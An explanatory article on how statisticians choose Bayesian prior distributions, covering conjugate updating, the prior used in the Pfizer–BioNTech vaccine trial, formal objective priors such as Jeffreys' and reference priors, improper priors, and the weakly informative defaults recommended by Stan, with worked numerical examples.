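# How analysts choose Bayesian prior distributions, and why the choice is called more art than science

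## What is a prior distribution, and when does it affect the answer?

A prior distribution, or prior, is the set of probabilities an analyst assigns to the possible values of an unknown quantity before using the current data. The quantity might be the death rate after an operation, the efficacy of a vaccine, or the year in which some technology arrives. Every Bayesian analysis needs a prior. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), treats this requirement as the main difference between Bayesian statistics and the frequentist approach, which assigns probabilities to data but never to the unknown quantity.

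Choosing a prior is often called more art than science. The choice hardly matters in some analyses, because any sensible prior leads to the same conclusion, but in others the prior almost entirely determines the conclusion. A little arithmetic is enough to show which case applies.

### Bayes' theorem

In a simplified example, a trial gives half its volunteers a vaccine and half a placebo, and the vaccine is either useless or 90% effective. One volunteer falls ill, and that volunteer had received the placebo. If the vaccine is useless, the chance that the ill volunteer comes from the placebo group is 50%. If it is 90% effective, vaccinated people fall ill at a tenth of the placebo rate, so ten in every eleven cases come from the placebo group, and the chance is 91%. These two numbers are the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the unknown quantity.

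An analyst who began with 50% on each possibility now multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood. That gives 0.25 for "useless" and 0.455 for "effective". Dividing each by their total, so that they add up to 100%, gives 35% and 65%. These probabilities are the posterior distribution, or posterior. A colleague who has watched many vaccines fail, and who began with only 10% on "effective", does the same calculation and ends at 17%. Both now think "effective" is more likely than they did before, but they still disagree because they started with different priors.

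When the quantity can take any value in a range, a curve replaces the list of probabilities. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, writes the theorem in its general form:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ

Here θ (theta) is the unknown quantity, D is the data, p(θ) is the prior, p(D | θ) is the likelihood and p(θ | D) is the posterior. The integral adds up the products over every value of θ, so it replaces the total used above. Analysts usually summarise a posterior by its mean and a 95% credible interval, a range that contains the quantity with 95% posterior probability.

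### Two rules for updating

For most models, a computer has to do the integral. But with two families of curves, the calculation takes little more than addition, and it is easy to see how much weight the prior has.

For a proportion θ, the usual prior is the beta distribution. Beta(a, b) is a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose height is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b). If the data contain s successes and f failures, the likelihood is proportional to θ^s × (1−θ)^f. Multiplying the two curves adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a + s, b + f), whose parameters are the prior counts plus the observed counts. Cook (2026), in *Posterior mean*, rewrites the posterior mean, (a + s)/(a + b + s + f), as an average of the prior mean and the observed proportion, with weights a + b and s + f. The prior therefore has the same influence on the posterior mean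 as a + b extra observations would, and a + b is called its effective sample size.

A uniform prior, which treats all proportions as equally plausible, is Beta(1, 1) and so counts as two observations. These have more influence when the sample is small. The BUGS Book's *Prior distributions*, a textbook chapter, compares several vague priors for the death rate in surgery, first with 0 deaths in 10 operations and then with 10 in 100. With the small sample, the uniform prior gives a mean death rate of 8.3%, while Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common choice, gives 4.5%. With the larger sample, the means are 10.8% and 10.4%.

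For a measured quantity such as a weight, analysts often use the normal distribution, the bell curve. The convenient number here is the precision, which is one divided by the variance, so that a narrow curve has a high precision. The posterior precision is the prior precision plus the precision of the observation, as Nosedal, in *Bayesian Inference for Normal Mean*, derives. The posterior mean is again a weighted average:

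posterior mean = (τ₀ × prior mean + τ × observation) / (τ₀ + τ)

where τ₀ is the precision of the prior and τ that of the observation. In Cook's reading, each source of information counts according to the confidence one has in it. If single observations have standard deviation σ and the prior has standard deviation ω, the effective sample size is σ²/ω².

In a deliberately silly example, the statistician Andrew Gelman imagines a bathroom scale whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 kg. His prior for the user's weight is a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10,000 kg. This prior is unrealistic because it puts half the probability on negative weights, but its effective sample size is only one ten-billionth of a reading, and it shifts a reading of 70 kg by seven millionths of a gram. The astronomer Bill Jefferys commented that the example works only because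 the scale is so precise. He gave the example of a baseball player with 15 hits in the season's first 45 at-bats, an average of .333. Past players suggest a beta prior with a mean of about .25 and a standard deviation of about .04. That prior has an effective sample size of about 116 at-bats, more than twice the data, and it lowers the estimate to .273.

Some priors don't contain counts that can be read off directly. For the general case, Morita, Thall and Müller (2008), in *Determining the Effective Sample Size of a Parametric Prior*, start with a very vague prior and update it with hypothetical samples of increasing size. They then find the sample size at which the result is about as informative as the prior being measured.

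### The vaccine trial of 2020

Pfizer and BioNTech's 2020 trial of their COVID-19 vaccine used the beta rule for its main result. The companies randomly assigned 43,548 people to vaccine or placebo. Among those with no sign of earlier infection, 170 fell ill with COVID-19 at least a week after the second dose, 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group.

Vaccine efficacy (VE) is the proportion by which a vaccine cuts the rate of illness. It is an awkward quantity to put a prior on, because it stops at 100% in one direction and has no limit in the other (a harmful vaccine has negative efficacy). The trial's statisticians worked instead with θ, the share of all cases that fall in the vaccine group. With groups of equal size,

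θ = (1 − VE) / (2 − VE)

A useless vaccine gives θ = 0.5, since cases then split evenly. An efficacy of 30% gives θ = 0.7/1.7, or 0.4118, and an efficacy of 95% gives θ just under 0.05.

Pfizer's *Protocol C4591001*, the plan for the trial, uses a Beta(0.700102, 1) prior on θ. Its mean is 0.4118, the share that corresponds to 30% efficacy, and the protocol describes this as pessimistic. For the trial to succeed at the final analysis, the posterior probability that efficacy exceeded the same 30% had to be above 98.6%.

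Senn (2021), a statistician who specialises in clinical trials, speculates that the first parameter has six significant digits because of rounding rather than careful thought. The designers probably started from the uniform Beta(1, 1), wanted a mean of 0.4118 instead of 0.5, kept the second parameter at 1 and solved for the first. If they had used the unrounded mean, 0.7/1.7, the first parameter would have been exactly 0.7.

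The prior is also not centred on 30% in every sense, since Senn finds that its median efficacy is about 41%. The two figures differ because converting a mean to another scale does not generally give the mean on that scale, whereas converting a median does give the median. The prior's 95% interval for efficacy runs from about −2,620%, which would mean the vaccine multiplied infections 27-fold, to 99.5%. Senn concludes that the prior clearly does not reflect what anybody believed before the trial.

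The prior made almost no difference because its effective sample size is 1.7 cases, compared with 170 observed cases. Adding the observed counts to the prior gives a posterior of Beta(8.700102, 163). Ji and Yuan (2026), in *Lessons Learned from the Bayesian Design and Analysis*, reconstruct this calculation and find a mean efficacy of 94.6%, with a 95% credible interval from 90.3% to 97.6%. When they use a prior with a tenth of the weight, or one that adds no cases, the mean rises to 95.0%.

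A sceptical prior such as Beta(50, 50) does affect the answer. It represents the belief of someone who has already seen 100 cases split evenly between vaccine and placebo, and it gives a probability of about 3 in 10,000 that efficacy is above 50%. The table compares this prior with the protocol's and the uniform one, applying each to the real data and then to an imaginary trial that stopped after 4 cases, 1 in the vaccine group and 3 in the placebo group. Each estimate converts the posterior mean of θ into an efficacy, which amounts to one minus the ratio of the two updated counts. The brackets contain 95% credible intervals.

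| Prior on θ | Effective sample size | Efficacy after 8 and 162 cases | Efficacy after 1 and 3 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.700102, 1), protocol | 1.7 | 94.7% (90.3% to 97.6%) | 57% (−123% to 96%) |
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 2 | 94.5% (90.1% to 97.5%) | 50% (−153% to 94%) |
| Beta(50, 50), sceptical | 100 | 73% (64% to 80%) | 4% (−42% to 35%) |

With 170 cases, the two vague priors give estimates within a fraction of a percentage point of each other. The sceptical prior supplies 100 of the 270 total counts, or 37% of the weight, and lowers the estimate by more than 20 percentage points. That large change in the estimate would not have changed the decision to declare the trial a success, because the posterior probability that efficacy exceeds 30% is above 99.99% under all three priors.

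With only 4 cases, the choice of prior matters more. The raw counts suggest an efficacy of 67%, but none of the priors gives that estimate. Even the estimates from the two vague priors now differ by seven points, though their intervals are so wide that neither estimate tells us much. The estimate from the sceptical prior is still close to zero. The probability that efficacy exceeds 30% is 75% under the protocol's prior, 68% under the uniform one and 5% under the sceptical one.

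The prior made little difference in the real trial, and the philosopher Deborah Mayo questioned the need for it in a comment to Senn. She quoted the statistician R. A. Fisher, who had asked what purpose a prior serves in the reasoning if one could leave it out and draw the same inferences. One answer is that analysts need a prior to calculate a posterior, and they need a posterior to make the kind of direct statement that Ji and Yuan want trials to report, such as a 98% probability that the vaccine is more than 90% effective. Senn thought that good design and conduct of the trial mattered more than the choice between the two schools.

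### When the prior matters

The prior most clearly affects the answer when data are scarce, which depends on the number of informative observations. That number may be far smaller than the number of participants. The same vaccine trial had more than 43,000 participants but recorded only 10 severe cases after the first dose, 1 in the vaccine group and 9 in the placebo group. With those 10 cases, the protocol's prior gives an efficacy of 83% against severe disease, while a Beta(50, 50) prior gives 14%. The FDA makes a related point about early looks at a trial's results, when the sample is effectively small even if the planned trial is large.

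A large dataset can also contain little information about the quantity of interest. Suppose that researchers follow ten thousand patients in five hospitals and want to know how much death rates vary from one hospital to another. They have only five hospitals to compare, however many patients they follow. The BUGS Book says that the answer can be very sensitive to the prior when estimating the spread between groups, and recommends thinking in advance about which values are reasonable. Using a prior meant to be vague doesn't solve the problem because, as the FDA warns, it may put weight on values that everyone knows to be unlikely, and the data will be too weak to remove it.

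The prior also matters in models with many unknown quantities, or parameters, because each parameter gets only a slice of the data. If the vaccine trial had estimated a separate efficacy for each of 40 subgroups, with nothing to link them, its 170 cases would have left about four for each, and the last column of the table would have applied. Priors that look harmless one at a time can also combine into a strong claim. If a machine needs all ten of its parts to work, and each part gets its own uniform prior for the chance that it works, the prior probability that the machine works is one half to the tenth power, or about 1 in 1,000.

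When analysts compare hypotheses, the width of a prior can affect the conclusion even when there is plenty of data and the estimate itself has stopped changing.

None of this shows which prior is right. The 162 placebo cases that make the sceptic's Beta(50, 50) look perverse came after the prior had to be chosen. The FDA considers sceptical priors reasonable when several closely related drugs have failed, and an analyst who knew of such failures might have defended one before the trial began. Bayes' theorem turns any of these priors into a posterior, but it doesn't determine which one to start from, so analysts have to justify that choice some other way.

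## Can a rule derive the prior from ignorance alone?

An analyst who knows nothing about a quantity can try to keep personal judgement out of the prior by using a formal rule to turn that ignorance into a distribution. Anyone who applied the same rule to the same problem would get the same prior. Statisticians call such a prior objective or noninformative. Kass and Wasserman (1996) reviewed more than ten of these rules in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*. The rules often give different priors for the same problem, and most require the analyst to make some further choice.

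### The principle of indifference

The oldest rule, the principle of indifference or insufficient reason, gives every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to think one more probable than another. For an unknown proportion θ, this means the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which Thomas Bayes used in his essay of 1763. On one historian's reading, he argued from observable results, saying that someone who knows nothing about θ should think every number of successes in n trials, from 0 to n, equally likely, and that the uniform prior implies this.

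Pierre-Simon Laplace used the same prior to predict the next trial. Suppose that n trials have produced s successes. The beta rule turns Beta(1, 1) into Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1). If the analyst knew θ, the chance of success on the next trial would simply be θ. Since the analyst doesn't, the chance is the average of θ over the posterior, which is the posterior mean:

P(success next time) = ∫ θ p(θ | D) dθ = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

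This is Laplace's rule of succession. It amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so after ten successes in ten trials, the estimated probability of success on the next trial is 11/12 rather than 1.

The principle needs a list of possibilities, and the answer depends on the list. Kass and Wasserman repeat an example about the star Sirius. If the possibilities are "life" and "no life", the probability of life there is 1/2. If they are "life", "planets without life" and "no planets", it is 1/3. Kass and Wasserman don't think this matters much in practice, because scientific judgement usually suggests a sensible list. But the prior then depends on that judgement as well as the rule.

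The difficulty is harder to avoid with continuous quantities. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, a flat prior on the side gives a probability of 1/2 that a cube's side is below 1 cm. A flat prior on the volume, which can be up to 8 cubic centimetres, gives a probability of 1/8 that the volume is below 1 cubic centimetre. The two probabilities should be equal, because a cube's side is below 1 cm exactly when its volume is below 1 cubic centimetre.

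In general, if ψ is another way of describing θ, a density converts from one scale to the other by

p(ψ) = p(θ) × |dθ/dψ|

A flat density stays flat only when the last factor is constant, as in a change from centimetres to inches. For a proportion, a common alternative scale is the log-odds, φ = log[θ/(1 − θ)], for which dθ/dφ = θ(1 − θ). A prior that is flat in θ therefore has a peak at even odds on the log-odds scale. Going the other way, a prior that is flat in the log-odds becomes

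p(θ) ∝ 1 / [θ(1 − θ)]

which piles up near 0 and 1. This is Haldane's prior, named after the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, and it corresponds to Beta(0, 0). Someone who claims to know nothing about a proportion could use either prior, and nothing in the principle of indifference favours one over the other.

### Jeffreys' rule

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys wanted a rule that would give the same answer on every scale. His proposal of 1946 uses the Fisher information, which measures how well the data can be expected to distinguish a value of θ from its neighbours:

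I(θ) = −E[d² log p(x | θ) / dθ²]

Here E stands for the average over the data x that θ would produce. Jeffreys' prior is proportional to the square root of I(θ).

For a proportion, take a single trial and let x be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The log-likelihood is x log θ + (1 − x) log(1 − θ), and its second derivative is −x/θ² − (1 − x)/(1 − θ)². The average of x is θ, so

I(θ) = 1/θ + 1/(1 − θ) = 1 / [θ(1 − θ)]

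The square root of the Fisher information for one trial is θ^(−1/2) × (1 − θ)^(−1/2), which is the shape of Beta(1/2, 1/2). Adding trials multiplies the information by a constant, which does not change the shape.

To see that the result survives a change of variable, note that the chain rule gives I(ψ) = I(θ) × (dθ/dψ)². Taking square roots,

√I(ψ) = √I(θ) × |dθ/dψ|

and the last factor is the same one that converts any density from θ to ψ. An analyst can therefore apply the rule to θ and convert the result, or convert first and apply the rule to ψ, and will end up with the same prior. On the log-odds scale, for example, both routes give a density proportional to √[θ(1 − θ)].

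The rule in effect finds a scale on which the data are equally informative everywhere, then uses a flat prior on that scale. Berger, Bernardo and Sun show in *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism* that the scale for a proportion θ is the arcsine of √θ. This scale stretches the values near 0 and 1, because it takes much less data to distinguish 1% from 2% than 50% from 51%.

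Because the rule averages over data that might have occurred, the prior depends on how the experimenter planned to collect them. Suppose an experiment produces nine failures and then a success. If the plan was to run ten trials, the prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2) and the posterior mean is 13.6%. If the plan was to continue until the first success, the prior is proportional to θ^(−1) × (1 − θ)^(−1/2) and the posterior mean is 9.5%. With any fixed prior, both plans would give the same estimate. Kass and Wasserman also point out that when an analyst combines an experiment of each type, the final posterior depends on which experiment came first.

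The rule does worse when there are many unknowns. Jeffreys himself rejected its result for the normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation. If the rule is extended to several groups with a common standard deviation, an analyst estimating ten means from 30 observations ends up no less certain about each mean than an analyst estimating only one. Jeffreys recommended treating the means separately from the other parameters.

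Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015) give a more extreme case in *Overall Objective Priors*. A table has 1,000 categories but only three observations, two in one category and one in another. Jeffreys' rule adds half an imaginary observation to every category, 500 in all, so the two categories that contain all the data get a combined probability of only 4/503, or 0.8%. A uniform prior adds a whole observation to each category, which lowers the figure to 0.5%. Berger and his co-authors know of no problem with several unknowns in which they would recommend Jeffreys' rule.

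### Reference priors

José Bernardo suggested a different definition of ignorance in 1979. Someone who knows little about a quantity has a lot to learn from data, so the analyst should look for the prior under which the data are expected to teach the most. The expected gain in information is

∫ p(x) ∫ p(θ | x) log[p(θ | x) / p(θ)] dθ dx

The inner integral, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. The outer integral averages this divergence over all the datasets possible under the prior and the model.

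Maximising the expression for a fixed number of observations leads to strange priors. For a single toss of a coin, the best prior puts half the probability on a coin that always lands heads and half on one that always lands tails, because one toss would then show which coin it is. Bernardo therefore let the number of observations grow without limit. Berger, Bernardo and Sun turned his informal argument into a rigorous definition in *The formal definition of reference priors* (2009). With one unknown and a well-behaved model, the reference prior is the same as Jeffreys' prior.

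With several unknowns the two can differ, because the analyst has to say which quantity is of interest. This choice matters because a prior that is uninformative about one quantity can be informative about another. Suppose a laboratory measures each of a very large number of quantities once, with an error variance of 1. A flat prior on each quantity gives sensible estimates of the individual quantities. But the same priors overestimate the average of the squared quantities by 2, with a posterior tightly concentrated around the wrong value. Measurement error inflates the average squared reading by 1, and the posterior adds another 1 for uncertainty.

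An analyst who wants one prior for everything must compromise. For the table with 1,000 categories, the 2015 paper recommends adding only a thousandth of an observation to each. The two occupied categories then get probabilities of 50% and 25%, and the other 998 share the remaining 25%. Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, argues that this prior is inadequate when some categories are empty and defends the uniform prior instead. Specialists have not settled on a rule for one of the simplest models with several unknowns.

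### Maximum entropy

Analysts are rarely completely ignorant, and the physicist Edwin Jaynes developed a rule for cases where they know a few definite facts. It selects the distribution with the greatest entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

among all those that agree with the facts. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, so the rule looks for the least committed distribution. Without any constraints, the answer is the uniform distribution. If the analyst knows the average of some quantity x, the answer has the form pᵢ ∝ exp(λxᵢ), with λ chosen to match that average. For a die whose long-run average is 4.5 rather than 3.5, the probabilities rise by about 45% from each face to the next, from 5.4% for a one to 34.7% for a six.

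The rule has been very successful in image processing and signal analysis. As a general account of belief, however, it can conflict with Bayes' theorem, which Kass and Wasserman illustrate with an example from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. An analyst who knows only that a die averages 3.5 gives each face a probability of 1/6. If the analyst then learns that the latest roll was odd, Bayes' theorem gives one, three and five a probability of 1/3 each. If the analyst instead adds "the result is odd" to the list of constraints and maximises entropy again, the probabilities are 22%, 32% and 47%, because the average still has to be 3.5. The analyst must decide whether to treat a piece of information as a constraint or an observation, because the rule doesn't specify which it is.

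The difficulty with cubes also affects maximum entropy. For a continuous quantity, entropy depends on the scale used unless it is defined relative to a base distribution. Kass and Wasserman consider choosing this base almost as hard as choosing a prior, which makes the method rather circular.

### Priors with infinite total probability

Many of these rules lead to improper priors, whose total probability is infinite, such as Haldane's prior or a flat prior over all real numbers. An improper prior isn't a probability distribution, so Bayes' theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. Analysts use the formula anyway, and often the likelihood falls off fast enough to make the posterior a proper distribution. For example, a flat prior and a single normal measurement give a posterior centred on the reading, with the same spread as the measurement error.

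Sometimes the posterior is improper too. In the earlier example of death rates in five hospitals, let τ² be the variance between hospitals. A prior on τ² proportional to 1/τ² yields no proper posterior here, although analysts often use the same form for the variance of ordinary measurements. The data can never rule out that the hospitals are identical, so the likelihood stays above zero at τ² = 0, and the area under 1/τ² close to that point is infinite. A prior on τ² proportional to 1/τ avoids the problem.

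The formal rules don't all prevent an improper posterior. Ramos, Achire Quispe and colleagues (2025), in *Objective Bayesian inference for the Dhillon distribution*, applied three of them to the same model. Jeffreys' rule and the reference prior gave proper posteriors, but the maximal data information prior gave an improper one.

Cutting off the prior at some tiny value makes both it and the posterior proper, but the result then depends on an arbitrary limit. In the hospital example, each tenfold reduction in the cut-off adds the same amount of weight near zero, so the analyst can make the hospitals look as similar as desired by lowering it. In a 2015 paper, Berger and his co-authors consider such vague proper priors more dangerous than openly improper ones. The analyst usually notices an improper posterior because the computation fails to converge, but with a vague proper prior it may run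 smoothly and return an arbitrary answer.

Even a proper posterior can be misleading. The 2009 paper discusses a puzzle that amounts to this. A machine holds a hidden whole number and displays either half of it (rounded down), twice it, or twice it plus one, each with probability 1/3. If it displays 20, the hidden number must be 40, 41 or 10. A flat prior over all whole numbers makes these equally likely, so the hidden number exceeds the displayed one with probability 2/3, and the same holds for nearly any display. Yet whatever the hidden number is, the machine displays a smaller number with probability only 1/3. A prior proportional to one over the hidden number fixes the discrepancy. With that prior, when the machine displays 20, the probability that the hidden number is larger is 33%.

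No proper prior can produce a contradiction of this kind. *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors* (Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié, 2026) shows that no proper prior can come close to reproducing such a posterior, on average over the possible data. This undermines the usual defence of improper priors, that they stand in for very wide proper ones. The defence works for some improper priors but not others, so the analyst has to check each case.

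### No successes in ten trials

The earlier surgical example, with no deaths in ten operations, compared the uniform prior with Jeffreys' prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2). The table counts each death as a "success". It adds Haldane's prior, a larger sample of 5 successes in 30 trials, and an upper limit that θ stays below with 95% posterior probability.

| Prior | Justification | Chance next time, after 0 in 10 | 95% upper limit, after 0 in 10 | Chance next time, after 5 in 30 |
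|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | Indifference about θ | 8.3% | 23.8% | 18.8% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | Same answer on every scale | 4.5% | 17.1% | 17.7% |
| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | Indifference about the log-odds | 0 | none | 16.7% |

The priors differ by at most one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. But when there are no real successes, the estimate depends entirely on the imaginary ones.

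The zero in the last row is a limit, because with no successes Haldane's prior gives a posterior proportional to θ^(−1) × (1 − θ)^9, which has infinite area near zero and therefore no mean. A Beta(ε, ε) prior gives a posterior mean of ε/(10 + 2ε), which shrinks to zero with ε, and Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié show that such beta priors approach Haldane's in a precise sense. Taken literally, an estimate of zero would mean that a death is impossible after ten safe operations, or after just one, so few surgeons would say the prior expresses ignorance.

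Medical researchers have a rule of thumb, the rule of three, that sets the 95% upper limit on an event's probability at 3/n when the event has not occurred in n trials. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that among the common noninformative priors, only the uniform prior and the economist Arnold Zellner's prior agree with this rule. After 0 events in 100 trials, the uniform prior gives an upper limit of 2.9%, while Jeffreys' prior gives 1.9%. The priors still disagree after ten times as many trials because no events have occurred.

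### Priors as conventions

Jeffreys at first believed that evidence determines a single correct probability, and in 1931 he wrote that anyone who assigned a different one was "simply wrong". Kass and Wasserman trace how his view changed. He still believed in an initial state of ignorance, but by 1955 he thought that there might be many equally good ways to represent it, and that scientists could choose one "by international agreement", as they had with units of measurement. On this view, a formal prior is a convention like the metre, which scientists can adopt without proving that it is the true unit of length.

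Most specialists in objective priors now hold a similar view. Berger, Bernardo and Sun write in their handbook chapter on objective Bayesian inference that "there is no unambiguous objectivity". They recommend finding priors that carry little information in some sense and perform well, and then agreeing as a profession to use them.

A shared convention makes results easier to compare. Two laboratories that use the same default prior will report different results only if their data or models differ, and a reader with more knowledge can use the default analysis as a baseline. Statisticians haven't agreed on one default for every model, so some analysts report results under several. *Bayesian inference of risk differences for multi-group bilateral data* (2026), for example, uses uniform, Jeffreys and reference priors.

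A stronger argument is that some conventional priors have good long-run error rates. A method for producing 95% intervals should capture the true value in about 95% of repeated uses, whatever that value is. For a proportion, the interval in most introductory textbooks often misses this target. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that when the true proportion is 0.5%, the textbook interval captures it 94.5% of the time with 591 trials but only 79.2% of the time with 592. After no successes in ten trials, the interval shrinks to the single point zero. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend either the interval from Jeffreys' prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), or a very similar one devised by Edwin Wilson. This recommendation doesn't depend on whether Jeffreys' prior represents ignorance, and even a statistician who rejects Bayesian reasoning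 could accept it.

A general mathematical result also helps explain this performance. For one unknown in a regular model, the error in the coverage of a one-sided interval normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With Jeffreys' prior it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so four times as much data cuts the error to a quarter rather than a half.

But the result describes what happens as samples grow, and the choice of prior matters most when they are small. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood*, object that reference priors, maximum-entropy priors and priors designed for accurate coverage all rely on such large-sample arguments, which can fail when the effect is small or the model is complex. Kass and Wasserman considered Jeffreys' rule and its variants "the default among the defaults" when data are plentiful, but they similarly thought it dangerous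 to trust any default when the sample is small relative to the number of unknowns.

Kass and Wasserman also considered running the analysis under two formal rules to see whether the results agree, but warned that agreement may reveal more about the two priors than about the data. Disagreement is easier to interpret. The BUGS Book says that if the exact form of a vague prior affects the answer, the data are too weak to support a conclusion by themselves, and the analyst should stop trying to use a noninformative prior. For the ten operations, that would mean asking what surgeons already know about the death rate.

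## Why do many statisticians now start from weakly informative priors?

Surgeons may not be able to write down a distribution for the death rate after an operation, but they know that most patients survive. A weakly informative prior uses only this rough knowledge. It is a proper distribution that gives absurd values very little probability without strongly favouring any plausible value, although analysts differ on how much it should rule out. *Penalising model component complexity* (Simpson, Rue and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of adults' heights and weights. Few analysts could name the right prior for these, but any analyst could exclude adults who are five metres tall or weigh two kilograms.

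Many statisticians now prefer such priors to flat ones because a flat prior can imply things that nobody believes.

### What flat priors imply

Suppose a study estimates the effect of a treatment as 1, with a standard error of 1. Chance alone often produces an estimate this large when the treatment does nothing. With a flat prior, the posterior is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, which puts the probability of a positive effect at 84%. In a blog post, *What's wrong with Bayes*, Gelman points out that an analyst who believes this should offer odds of 5 to 1 that the effect is positive. He writes that anyone who kept making such bets on noise would soon go bankrupt.

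A normal(0, 1) prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, gives a more cautious estimate. The posterior mean is 0.5, the posterior standard deviation is 0.71, and the probability of a positive effect is 76%. If the true effects in a field followed this prior, an analyst who staked $5 to win $1 on the effect being positive after every such estimate would lose an average of 44 cents a bet.

One commenter objected that the bet is fair when the true value could be anywhere, as when a precise gauge measures an object that someone has only glanced at. Gelman replied that using a flat prior means assuming that very large effects are quite possible, and that analysts shouldn't feel comfortable with the bet in typical studies. They disagree less about the arithmetic than about whether true effects are usually large compared with the standard error, which is the case for the gauge but not for most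 treatments.

Wide priors can be even more misleading when the analyst works on a transformed scale. Models of yes-or-no outcomes usually work with log-odds. A normal(0, 10) prior on the log-odds, though it looks vague, puts about 65% of its weight on probabilities below 1% or above 99% (log-odds below −4.6 or above 4.6) and only 17% on probabilities between 10% and 90%. An analyst who used it for a surgical death rate would be assuming that probably either almost everyone survives or almost everyone dies. After no deaths in ten operations, this prior gives an estimated death rate of about 1%, compared with 8.3% under the uniform prior.

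Making the prior wider makes this worse. Stan, a project that develops software for Bayesian analysis, warns in its guide to priors that a normal(0, 500) prior puts 62% of its probability on values above 250 or below -250. Such values are absurd for most regression coefficients, which measure how strongly each input affects the outcome.

### Putting variables on a common scale

A default prior has to account for units if it is to rule out absurd effects automatically. The effect of one year of age is twelve times the effect of one month, so the same prior can't suit both. Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) solved this in *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* by rescaling the inputs first. They shift each yes-or-no input to have a mean of 0, leaving its two values one unit apart. They rescale every other input to have a mean of 0 and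 a standard deviation of 0.5, so that one unit takes a person from a fairly low value to a fairly high one.

They then use the general knowledge that a single input rarely changes the log-odds by as much as 5, which would move a probability from 1% to 50%, or from 50% to 99%. Their proposed default for each coefficient is a Cauchy distribution with centre 0 and scale 2.5. The Cauchy is a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails than the normal, so it pulls small estimates towards zero but occasionally allows a very large one. With this scale, 30% of the probability lies outside the range from -5 to 5.

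The paper applied this prior to American election surveys. In the 1964 survey, no black respondent supported the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater. Without a prior, the estimated coefficient for race therefore heads toward negative infinity, and standard software reports the value it has reached when it stops. The Cauchy prior produced a finite, stable estimate for 1964 and hardly changed the estimates for other years.

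In a second example, researchers gave four doses of a toxin to 20 animals. The prior lowered the coefficient for dose from 10.2, which means that moving from a fairly low dose to a fairly high one multiplies the odds of death by about 27,000, to 5.4, which means that it multiplies them by about 220. With so few animals, the data were compatible with both estimates.

Stan's online recommendations later sorted priors into five levels, which Healthcare Economist's *How to choose a Bayesian prior* (2019) reproduces. The recommendations assume that the analyst has already chosen sensible units, so that 1 might stand for a standard dose of a drug or one standard deviation of a test score. The last column gives each prior's probability of an effect larger than one unit in either direction.

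| Level | Example | Probability of an effect larger than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Equal density everywhere | Not defined |
| Very vague but proper | normal(0, 1,000,000) | Over 99.999% |
| Very weakly informative | normal(0, 10) | 92% |
| Generic weakly informative | normal(0, 1) | 32% |
| Specific informative | normal(0.4, 0.2) | 0.1% |

Stan's package rstanarm applies a default of this general kind automatically. For an ordinary regression, the prior on each coefficient is

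normal(0, 2.5 × sd(y) / sd(x))

where sd(y) and sd(x) are the standard deviations of the outcome and the input. In the guide's example, the outcome is the fuel economy of cars in miles per gallon, with a standard deviation of 6.03, and one input is weight in thousands of pounds, with a standard deviation of 0.98. The prior on the effect of an extra thousand pounds therefore has a standard deviation of 15.4 miles per gallon. The remaining scatter around the regression line gets an exponential prior with a mean of sd(y).

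For yes-or-no outcomes, the package replaces sd(y) with 1. The resulting normal prior gives fairly large effects about the same probability as the Cauchy prior proposed in 2008, but gives enormous effects much less. When an input moves from one standard deviation below its mean to one above, the log-odds have a 32% chance of changing by more than 5 under the normal prior and a 30% chance under the Cauchy. The chance of a change of more than 20 is 1 in 16,000 under the normal prior and 1 in 13 under the Cauchy.

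Light-tailed priors, such as the normal, have a drawback if the analyst gets the scale wrong. Michael Betancourt, in a case study for Stan, simulated a company whose income depends on rainfall, with each centimetre of rain changing income by −$250. With only five days of data and flat priors, the 95% interval for this effect ran from −$2,120 to $2,850. Normal(0, 1) priors, in units of $1,000, narrowed it to between −$490 and $1,250, and Cauchy priors did almost as well. Betancourt then raised the company's income on a dry day from $1,000 to $10,000 without changing the priors. The normal prior kept the estimate of dry-day income far too low, while the Cauchy prior let it reach about the right value.

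### The spread between groups

The prior can strongly affect an estimate of the spread between groups, as with the five hospitals. The standard teaching example comes from eight American schools that tested short-term coaching for the verbal part of the SAT, a college entrance exam. According to *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), each school ran a randomised experiment and estimated the effect of coaching after adjusting for students' earlier scores. The estimated gains were 28, 8, −3, 7, −1, 1, 18 and 12 points, with standard errors between 9 and 18.

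The usual model assumes that the schools' true effects follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean and an unknown standard deviation, τ. τ determines how far each school's estimate moves towards the average. If τ is zero, coaching works equally well everywhere, and the best estimate for every school is 7.7 points. If τ is 10, the estimate for the first school is 14 points, and if τ is very large, it stays at that school's own result of 28. The eight results are most probable when τ is zero, but they are still 40% as probable when τ is 10.

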